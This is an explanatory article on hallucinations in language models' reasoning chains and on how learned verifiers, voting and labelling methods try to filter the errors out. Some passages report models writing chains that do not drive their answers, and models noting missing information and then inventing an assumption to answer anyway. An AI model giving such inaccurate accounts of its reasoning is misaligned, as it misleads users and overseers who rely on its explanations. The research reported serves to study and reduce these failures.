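# Hallucination in language models' reasoning chains, and whether learned verifiers can filter out the errors

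## What is a hallucination in a reasoning chain, and what does a verifier do?

A reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and they tend to do better on questions that take several steps when they write the steps out first. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which three cars are in a car park and two more arrive, and the model writes 3 + 2 = 5 before it answers 5. The chain is part of the model's output, and *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it need not be a transcript of the computation inside the model.

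Reasoning chains contain mistakes, some of which are invented facts. A common defence is to run the model many times on the same question and have a second model, the verifier, score the attempts and pick one. How well this works depends partly on the kind of mistake.

### Factual errors and derivation errors

Definitions of hallucination vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, which it treats as a special case of error. Yu and colleagues use it for content that lacks the support the task requires, so even a true statement can count if the task required every claim to come from a supplied document and that statement did not. Both uses fit a broad definition of hallucination as a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, in either its reasoning chain or its answer.

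A step in a reasoning chain can contain a factual error, which is a false statement about the world, or a derivation error, which means the step does not follow from the steps before it. Correcting a factual error may require outside evidence, while correcting a derivation error requires redoing the step.

The proportions of factual and reasoning errors depend heavily on the task. *HalluGuard* (2026) found that about 98% of wrong outputs on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, were reasoning errors and about 2% were factual. On a benchmark of general instructions, the factual share was 11%. Most research on verifiers uses mathematics, so a verifier that does well in these studies has mainly been shown to catch reasoning errors.

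A model can also make a factual error in a reasoning chain even when it has learned the fact. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) took false factual claims from reasoning chains, rewrote each as a standalone question and put it to the same model. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples, the model answered the standalone question correctly.

### Four answers to one question

Consider the question of how many years separate the opening of the Eiffel Tower (1889) from that of the Empire State Building (1931). The correct answer is 42. The model that writes the solutions is the generator, and each sampled solution, chain and final answer together, is a candidate. Because sampling involves chance, the same generator can produce four different candidates:

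| Candidate | Eiffel Tower | Empire State Building | Final answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1889 | 1931 | 42 | None |
| B | 1889 | 1930 | 41 | One factual error; the subtraction is right |
| C | 1889 | 1931 | 52 | One derivation error; the dates are right |
| D | 1887 | 1929 | 42 | Two factual errors that cancel out |

Someone who has never heard of either building can catch the error in C by redoing the subtraction. That check doesn't work for B, because its arithmetic is correct. In D, both dates are two years too early, so the difference between them is still right, and comparing it with the reference answer (the stored answer, here 42) doesn't reveal the errors.

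### Generating many candidates and selecting one

The generate-then-select procedure took its familiar form in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021). The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a GPT-3 model on the problems to serve as the generator. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 candidate solutions, the verifier scored them, and the system returned the highest-scoring one.

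With this arrangement a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a model of 175 billion that had the same training but answered only once. Cobbe and colleagues put the gain at roughly that of a thirtyfold increase in model size. The written steps mattered too: when they trained the smaller model to give the answer without a chain, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Those models are long out of date, but the procedure has lasted. Its name is best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe it as the most prevalent way of using a trained model to choose among samples. ("Reward model" is the usual name for a verifier in this literature.)

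Majority voting uses no verifier. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question and returned the most common final answer. On GSM8K this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They reasoned that correct chains reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while wrong chains reach different answers. Among the four candidates above, 42 wins with two votes against one each for 41 and 52, although one of its two votes comes from D. The method fails when most chains share a mistake. If the generator drew three more candidates with the 1930 date, 41 would win by four votes to two.

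Verifier-weighted voting combines the two methods. Each candidate votes for its own final answer, and its vote is weighted by its verifier score. Suppose a verifier fails to detect the false date in B and scores A at 0.6, B at 0.7, C at 0.1 and D at 0.3. Best-of-N selection returns B's answer, 41. Weighted voting returns the right answer, 42, because the votes from A and D add up to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, against 0.7 for 41. Without D's vote, 41 would win by 0.7 to 0.6.

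The evidence is mixed on which rule for choosing an answer is best. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that weighting votes by the verifier's scores cut final-answer errors by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scored candidate. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a stronger verifier and saw no noticeable gain from weighting. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, found the largest differences. With one OpenAI generator on GSM8K, majority voting reached 80.0%, the verifier alone 65.9% and the combination 82.3%. On kinship puzzles with the same generator, voting reached 43.8%, while the verifier reached 95.9% with or without votes. Votes seem to help most when the verifier is weak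 and the generator is usually right.

### Outcome, process and generative verifiers

An outcome verifier takes the question and a complete candidate solution and returns a single score, usually an estimate of the probability that the final answer is right. Its input does not include the reference answer, which is used only to label its training data.

A process verifier reads the same text and returns a score for each step. Ranking whole candidates requires combining these scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. If B's two dates and its subtraction score 0.95, 0.30 and 0.95, the product is about 0.27, and the low middle score marks the second date as the likely error. Other systems use the lowest score or the last one.

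The meaning of a step score also varies. Liu and colleagues distinguish verifiers that estimate whether a step is correct from verifiers that estimate how likely it is to lead to the right final answer. These estimates differ on D. After the chain has put the Eiffel Tower in 1887, the false date 1929 is the one that gives 42, so a verifier of the second kind ought to score that false statement highly.

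A generative verifier writes out its own check of a candidate solution before judging it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained one in *Generative Verifiers*. Its check ends with the question of whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". They sampled 32 checks per candidate and averaged the scores. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both, and the candidate applied the discount to $10 instead of $20. A verifier that only returned a number gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the bundle price, found the mistake and gave it 0.0015.

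The categories overlap because "generative" describes how a verifier reaches its verdict, while "outcome" and "process" describe what it judges. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a process verifier that writes a short rationale before its verdict on each step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an outcome verifier, though asked to judge only the final answer, can also go through the steps in its own chain first.

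### Why candidate D divides them

A faultless verifier of each type would return the following:

| Candidate | Outcome verifier | Process verifier (first date, second date, subtraction) | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accept | Right, right, right | Finds no error; accepts |
| B | Reject | Right, wrong, right | Corrects 1930 to 1931; rejects |
| C | Reject | Right, right, wrong | Redoes the subtraction; rejects |
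| D | Accept | Wrong, wrong, right | Corrects both dates; the verdict depends on the question put to it |

In the process column, each step is scored regardless of earlier mistakes. Uesato and colleagues were stricter and counted every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, so they would mark both B's date and its subtraction incorrect.

The three types of verifier agree on the overall verdict for A, B and C, but not for D, which has a right answer and a wrong chain. Whether a verifier should accept D depends on whether it is meant to judge the answer or the chain. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, call a response correct when its final answer matches the reference, so in their measurements accepting D is the right decision. Uesato and colleagues separately counted solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step, and reduced their share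 of right-answer solutions to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work. They tracked these solutions because bad chains that end in a right answer are much harder to filter out than chains that end in a wrong one, which are easy to catch. Accepting such chains can also misinform readers, since a student who reads D would learn two false dates.

Faulty chains that reach the right answer are uncommon in school arithmetic. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) hand-graded 105 chains in which a small Llama model had reached the reference answer on GSM8K. They judged 96 sound and six faulty, and the other three were for a problem whose reference answer was wrong. Li and colleagues suspected that such chains are more common on multiple-choice questions, which is plausible because a faulty chain can reach the right option by luck.

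In practice, an outcome verifier does not always accept a candidate like D. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation to which their verifier gave a low score. The low score was a mistake according to the training labels, but they describe it as correct. Uesato and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Their outcome verifiers' scores agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the answer labels used in training. They warned that the effect might be specific to their dataset, GSM8K. There is good reason to take the warning seriously here, because GSM8K problems state nearly all the facts they need, so a verifier can learn to mark down bad arithmetic without ever having to check a date.

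### Accept rates and coverage

Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects candidates outright. The true-accept rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. For example, if 40 of 100 candidates are correct, a verifier that accepts 36 of the correct ones and 15 of the 60 wrong ones has a true-accept rate of 90% and a false-accept rate of 25%. About 71% of the 51 accepted candidates are correct, compared with 40% of the original 100.

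Both rates depend on what counts as correct. Suppose a verifier accepts A, B and D and rejects C. If a candidate counts as correct when its final answer is right, the verifier has accepted both correct candidates and one of the two wrong ones, for a false-accept rate of 50%. If it counts as correct only when its chain is right, then only A is correct, and the same decisions give a false-accept rate of 67%, because the verifier has accepted two of the three wrong candidates.

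Coverage is the probability that at least one of the generator's N candidates is correct. If each candidate for a question has an independent chance p of being correct, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 20%, five candidates give a coverage of 67% and ten give 89%. Brown and colleagues measured the same small Llama model's coverage on a set of competition mathematics problems as 82.9% with 100 samples per problem and 98.44% with 10,000. Coverage is an upper limit on what selection can achieve, since no rule can pick a correct candidate that the generator never produced. Coverage is usually measured by final answers, in which case it also counts D as a success.

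A verifier needs only the text and some arithmetic to tell C from A. It needs the dates 1889 and 1931 to tell B or D from A, either stored in its weights or available to look up, and it must also have been trained to mark a candidate down for getting them wrong. Can a model trained on other models' solutions tell B and D from A?

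## How does a false statement in the chain affect the answer?

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own output. In candidate B, for instance, the subtraction uses the false date 1930. A false statement also makes related false statements more likely, even if no calculation uses it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains that a false premise in the text strengthens the association, learned in training, with a false continuation.

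A false statement doesn't always change the answer. Candidate D gets the right answer from two wrong dates, and sometimes a model would give the same answer whatever its chain contained. A verifier that filters out chains with false statements therefore improves accuracy only to the extent that those chains are more likely than others to end in wrong answers.

### Snowballing

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave the effect its usual name, snowballing. The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always gave the yes or no first and explained it afterwards. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then supported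 this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. The researchers then presented the false claims from such explanations to the same model in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these claims. The researchers hypothesise that the models produced them because they fit an answer already given.

The answer comes last in a reasoning chain, so the researchers' test with "Let's think step by step" added to the questions is more relevant. Accuracy improved greatly, with error rates of zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, about 95% of its chains contained a false claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately. In one chain, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when only two did, and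 the next step relied on the nonexistent flight. The more recent *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* similarly finds that models have usually learned the facts they get wrong in their chains.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured snowballing in newer models, using long factual texts instead of reasoning chains. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the ratio was 1.71. The larger model was still more accurate. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smaller model. After an unsupported claim, its rate was about 50% (29% × 1.71).

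False claims could also cluster because some topics are obscure. Chakrabarti checked for this by looking only at texts that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. In a further experiment, a stronger model adjusted the smaller model's choice of words between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed. The result suggests that snowballing is real, although the stronger model may also have helped by supplying information that the smaller one lacked.

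Snowballed claims are also harder to detect from the model's own uncertainty. Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled versions of a claim differ in meaning. In runs of unsupported claims, later claims scored about 30% lower than first claims, even though the later ones were nearly four times as common.

### How recalled facts help and harm

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning chains on factual questions, using three models that can run with reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Comparing the two modes of one model keeps its parametric knowledge (the facts stored in its weights) the same. The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks, for instance, who wrote a book or who a person is married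 to. The models answered each question up to 100 times, without access to search.

Switching reasoning on raised coverage for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. This is surprising because about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions involve only one step and so should need little reasoning. The few complex questions didn't clearly benefit more than the simple ones. The researchers therefore tested two other explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

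Writing a chain may help because it gives the model more computation before it answers. To test this, researchers replaced each chain with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. Real chains gave 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. Most of the gain on a single attempt therefore seems not to depend on the chain's content. However, filler of any length fell short of real chains in coverage, and extending it beyond about 2,000 tokens worsened the results on SimpleQA-Verified.

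The other possibility was that recalling some facts makes it easier to recall others. The researchers extracted the facts from each chain and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They gave the model this list either in place of its chain or as extra context with reasoning off. Both versions produced much higher coverage than filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the chain with the list worked as well as keeping the full chain. In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but it could when given the facts about the first nine from its chain.

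If true facts help a model recall the answer, false ones might mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact separately with web search. They discarded chains with no facts or with facts the checker couldn't confirm or refute, and sorted the rest into clean chains, in which every fact was correct, and hallucinated chains, in which at least one was wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean chains led to the correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated chains. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

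Some of the facts labeled "hallucinated" may be true but obscure, because the checker was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way. The researchers checked 20 facts by hand and found every label accurate, but that is a small sample.

### Why the comparison within each question matters

A bigger problem with these percentages is that hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, whether or not its chain contains a false fact. It writes 100 chains for each question. For the easy question, 80 are clean and 20 hallucinated; for the hard question, 20 are clean and 80 hallucinated. Across both questions, 74% of the clean chains and 26% of the hallucinated ones lead to correct answers. The gap is 48 percentage points, even though the false facts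 had no effect.

Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated chains for the same question. They used questions with at least ten chains of each type and left out those that the model always or never answered correctly. They plotted each question's accuracy with hallucinated chains against its accuracy with clean chains and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, which suggests that hallucinated chains do worse even on the same question, but that the gap is much smaller than in the overall percentages.

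Even this result needs some caution, because random error in the clean-chain accuracies would also pull the slope below 1, and some of those accuracies rest on as few as ten chains. The comparison is also only a correlation. When a model's recall fails in one attempt, it may produce both a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other. A stronger test would change a single fact in a chain and let the model continue from there.

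The researchers also estimated how much accuracy would improve if a system kept only certain chains and picked one of them at random:

| Chains kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that recall facts, all of them correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The total gain is about three percentage points on each set. On SimpleQA-Verified, two-thirds of it comes from choosing chains that recall any facts, and only 1.1 points come from requiring the facts to be correct. The 31.3% is well below the 41.4% for clean chains overall because the table weights every question equally, while the overall figure gives more weight to questions that produce many clean chains, and these questions tend to be easier.

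This is a small gain for a checker that could search the web. A learned verifier that relied on parametric knowledge would probably miss more of the false facts. Even perfect fact-checking would leave most of the wrong answers, since nearly 69% of answers from the clean chains were wrong. However, Gekhman and colleagues simulated a random choice among the remaining chains, so a verifier that also ranked them could do better.

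### When the chain and the answer disagree

A reasoning chain that contains a false statement can still end in the right answer. In *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Gao and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on ASDiv and SVAMP, two sets of simple math word problems, and had GPT-4o label which chains contained hallucinations. Some chains with hallucinations led to right answers, and some without them led to wrong ones. GPT-4o can mislabel chains, so some of these cases may be labeling errors.

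A faulty chain can reach the right answer when two errors cancel out, as in candidate D, or when a later step corrects an early mistake. In the second case, a process verifier may give the early step a low score and so reject a chain that ended up sound. To address this, Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained a second model to judge the chain as a whole, and combined its score (weighted 75%) with the lowest step score from a process verifier (weighted 25%). On ASDiv, the combination detected hallucinated chains with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms) of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the process verifier alone and 0.86 for the whole-chain judge alone. Faulty chains with right answers also cause problems when they are used to train verifiers.

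Several studies have also found the opposite case, in which the chain is right but the answer is wrong. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) calls this think-answer mismatch and identifies it as one of two behaviours that affect how factual a reasoning model is. The other is flaw repetition, in which the model repeats the same faulty logic across several attempts within a chain.

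In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) describe a particularly clear mismatch between a model's chain and its answer. When a problem lacks necessary information, a reasoning model often writes in its chain that the information is missing, but then makes up a convenient assumption and answers anyway. They trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had been instructed to abstain when appropriate. Ten training updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem cut this behaviour nearly tenfold, and the improvement carried over to history and science questions. The models could evidently already detect the missing information, since so little training made them act on it.

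In best-of-N selection, a verifier has to check whether the final answer follows from the chain. A process verifier that scores only the steps before the answer could give the maximum score to a candidate whose answer doesn't follow from those steps.

### Does the chain determine the answer?

If a model has in effect settled on its answer before it writes the chain, a false statement in the chain can't be what made the answer wrong. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They cut a chain short after each token, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to its eventual final answer. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

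CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the chain, p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole chain. The sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. If a model gives the answer 42 a probability of 0.9 from the first token of the chain to the last, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the final step and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is high.

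A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the chain. The researchers removed the answer from the chain and asked another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The chain passes if both attempts give the same answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues applied the measures to models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces whatever led to a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 tasks that included geometry, sudoku and matrix puzzles, and the reward depended only on the final answer. CIR fell during training on 19 of the tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

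The researchers then trained the model to answer directly, without a chain. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, it did about as well as with a chain, averaging five percentage points better. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the model trained with a chain did 18 points better. This supports the idea that the model didn't need its chains on the first group of tasks.

These are small models, and the researchers chose the tasks partly because they were difficult for Qwen2.5-3B, so the proportion of unimportant chains may be very different in larger models or on factual questions. CIR may also overstate how much a chain's content matters, because cutting a chain short removes computation as well as content, and Gekhman and colleagues' filler experiment showed that extra computation alone can help.

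On eight tasks where CIR and sufficiency had both been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on 64 example chains from a stronger model and then applied reinforcement learning. CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples. Adding CIR or sufficiency to the reward also improved both measures without reducing accuracy. This matters for process verifiers because the steps they score are a good guide to the answer only if the answer depends on them.

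### Does reasoning training increase hallucination?

Studies disagree on how a false statement in the chain affects the answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared several reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models hallucinated much more on all three benchmarks. The paper also examined 200 samples from one benchmark and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

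*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* found that the effect depends on how a model is trained. Models that first learned from example chains and then went through reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less. Models that had only one of these stages hallucinated more. The two papers are hard to reconcile completely, since DeepSeek-R1 went through both stages. Differences between the benchmarks may account for some of the conflict.

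Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that asking for a chain of thought reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons tested. They traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, such as getting the order of events wrong, rather than to missing knowledge. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* advises caution about this breakdown because it comes from one study and one dataset. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of prompting a model to reason, not the effect of training it to.

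Researchers agree more widely that reasoning training makes models worse at declining to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model that answered "I don't know" got the same reward as for a wrong guess, so it could only gain by guessing. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

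*AbstentionBench* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the models they were built on, even in mathematics and science. Letting one model reason for longer raised its accuracy but didn't improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models and also attributed it to reasoning training. The models' chains were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

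Shi and colleagues reversed most of the damage by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarding "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9% with the standard training. However, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. A smaller model barely changed until the share of unanswerable training problems reached 30%.

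The tests with answerable questions were all in mathematics, so the results don't show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that this can happen with other training methods. One 3-billion-parameter model, trained to abstain when the supplied documents didn't contain the answer, correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. Before this training, the model had correctly answered 43.2% of the questions it now declined.

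Reasoning training can therefore increase both the number of correct answers and the number of false ones. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines to answer 30. After training, it answers 55 correctly and 43 incorrectly, and declines 2. Its accuracy rises by 15 points, but it also gives 13 more false answers, so whether a study reports an improvement depends on what it measures.

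### Current models on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, reports accuracy and hallucination separately. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and does not penalise declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

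The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, an accurate model can score badly. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on the other ten has a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that answers ten correctly, gets five wrong and declines 85 has a rate of under 6%.

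Claude Fable 5.2's results show how much the measures can differ. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, as its scale suggests, the model answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Small models generally know far fewer facts, so it probably declines most of the questions.

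All three measures grade only the final response, so candidate D would get full credit.

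## How do a generator's errors get into a verifier's training data?

A verifier learns from labelled chains, most of which come from a generator that makes mistakes. If a label marks a chain as correct despite a false step, the verifier learns to accept that step. Such labels are common because checking a chain properly takes a lot of work. A program can compare final answers with very little computation, but even an expert may struggle to judge a single olympiad solution. The five main labelling methods differ in how much work they take and which errors they miss.

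### Matching the final answer

The simplest labeling method, which Cobbe and colleagues used, marks a chain as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer. This means it also marks as correct every chain that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, as candidate D does.

The number of such chains depends on how easily a faulty chain can land on the right answer. Suppose that a share s of the chains are sound and reach the right answer, and that the others guess and are right with probability g. The flawed share of the chains marked right is then

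(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If a generator writes 100 reasoning chains for a yes-or-no question and 40 of them are sound, half of the other 60 will reach the right answer by chance. Judging the chains by their final answers then marks 70 as correct, and 30 of those (43%) contain flawed reasoning.

| Type of question | Chance that a guess is right | Flawed share if 40% of chains are sound | Flawed share if 10% are sound |
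|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 43% | 82% |
| Four options | 25% | 27% | 69% |
| Open-ended | 2% | 3% | 15% |

Real generators don't guess at random, so the table is only a guide. It does suggest that contamination gets worse both when a question has few possible answers and when the generator often answers it wrong.

Errors in comparing answers also produce wrong labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that programs that compare answers by fixed rules rarely accept wrong answers in mathematics, but they reject 7–14% of right answers in mathematics and 42–65% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of the mismatches came from language, formatting or notation.

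A wrong reference answer is worse than a formatting mismatch, because every sound chain for that problem becomes a negative example and the only positive examples are chains that reach the same wrong answer.

### Matching steps against successful chains

A final answer doesn't show where a chain went wrong. In 2022, Li and colleagues built DiVeRSe, an early attempt to label individual steps without human help. It sampled 100 chains for each question, 20 from each of five prompts. Li and colleagues trained the verifier, a small text classifier, on chains for 1,000 questions per task.

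DiVeRSe labels every step as correct in a chain that reaches the right answer. If a chain reaches a wrong answer, DiVeRSe checks each step in order against the steps in the successful chains. It labels the first step without a match, and every step after it, as incorrect. In arithmetic, two steps match if they produce the same intermediate result. In other tasks, they match if a language model trained to compare sentences classifies them as having the same meaning.

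In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One successful chain calculates that she uses 7 eggs, has 9 left and earns $18. A wrong chain also starts with 3 + 4 = 7, but then multiplies those 7 eggs by $2 to get $14. The first step counts as right because 7 appears in a successful chain, and the second counts as wrong because 14 doesn't appear in any.

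The rule fails when a false step also appears in a chain that reaches the right answer by luck. One chain like D in the pool would make 1887 and 1929 acceptable dates in every other chain for that question. The rule also penalises a correct but unusual step and every step after it.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) checked this kind of labelling against 160 GSM8K steps they labelled by hand. Matching by number gave the right label 75.0% of the time. Matching by meaning gave it 61.3% or 75.6% of the time, depending on which model made the comparison. Their version compared steps with reference solutions instead of sampled chains, which probably gave each step fewer chances to match.

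DiVeRSe trains its verifier on both kinds of label at once. The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is

L = L₀ + α·L₁

L₀ is the penalty for misjudging whole chains, L₁ is the sum of the penalties for misjudging steps, and α sets how much the steps count. Li and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 0.3. If the verifier gives a step a probability p of being right, the penalty is −log p when the label is "right" and −log(1 − p) when it is "wrong". Suppose the verifier gives a step with a false date a probability of 0.1. The penalty is about 0.11 if the step is correctly labelled "wrong", but 2.30 if it is mislabelled "right". Training on the false label therefore raises the probability the verifier gives to the false step.

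To choose an answer, DiVeRSe uses verifier-weighted voting, which in symbols is

ŷ = argmax over y of Σ 1[yᵢ = y] · f(xᵢ, zᵢ, yᵢ)

where f is the verifier's probability for the i-th candidate, given its question x, chain z and answer y, and the bracket equals 1 if the candidate's answer is y and 0 otherwise. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, this vote beat both plain voting and the verifier alone, reaching 82.3% with a verifier trained without step labels. Adding the step labels lowered that to 81.5%. In five other pairings of model and task, step labels helped, but by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

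Li and colleagues discuss lucky chains in an appendix, but in connection with the prompts, not the verifier's labels. StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA had too few worked examples for the prompts, so the team had the model write chains and kept those that reached the right answer. They suspected that more bad chains got through on StrategyQA, where the answer is yes or no. DiVeRSe finished 3.0 points behind the best earlier result on that task, but only 0.8 points behind on CommonsenseQA. The same reasoning applies to the verifier, because its positive examples also only had to reach the right answer. The appendix gives CommonsenseQA four options per question, but the example in the paper has five, which would lower the 27% in the table above to 23%.

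### How often do right answers come from wrong steps?

Li and colleagues asked annotators to read chains that code-davinci-002 had written for 200 GSM8K questions. The annotators found no incorrect steps in the chains with right answers, although many chains contained unnecessary steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the right-answer chains came from 100 questions on which all three chains being compared had succeeded. Those questions were probably easy, so the model was less likely to have reached the right answers by luck.

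Later work on harder problems found many more faulty chains. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts look for the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a wrong step was:

| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
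| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

No generator stood out as much worse than the others, and the rate rose with difficulty for all of them.

Lucky guesses can't account for all of this. If a guess succeeded 2% of the time, as in the open-ended row of the earlier table, half of the right answers would come from faulty chains only if fewer than 2% of all chains were sound. The definition of an error probably explains part of the gap. The experts also marked a step as wrong if it left out a necessary justification, and a model can reach the right number on an olympiad problem without proving that it is right.

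*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports much higher rates for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of right answers came with flawed reasoning. In an example from the paper, a model is asked for 15% of 80, multiplies 80 by 0.2, and writes the result as 12. It used the wrong multiplier and then multiplied incorrectly, but 12 is the right answer.

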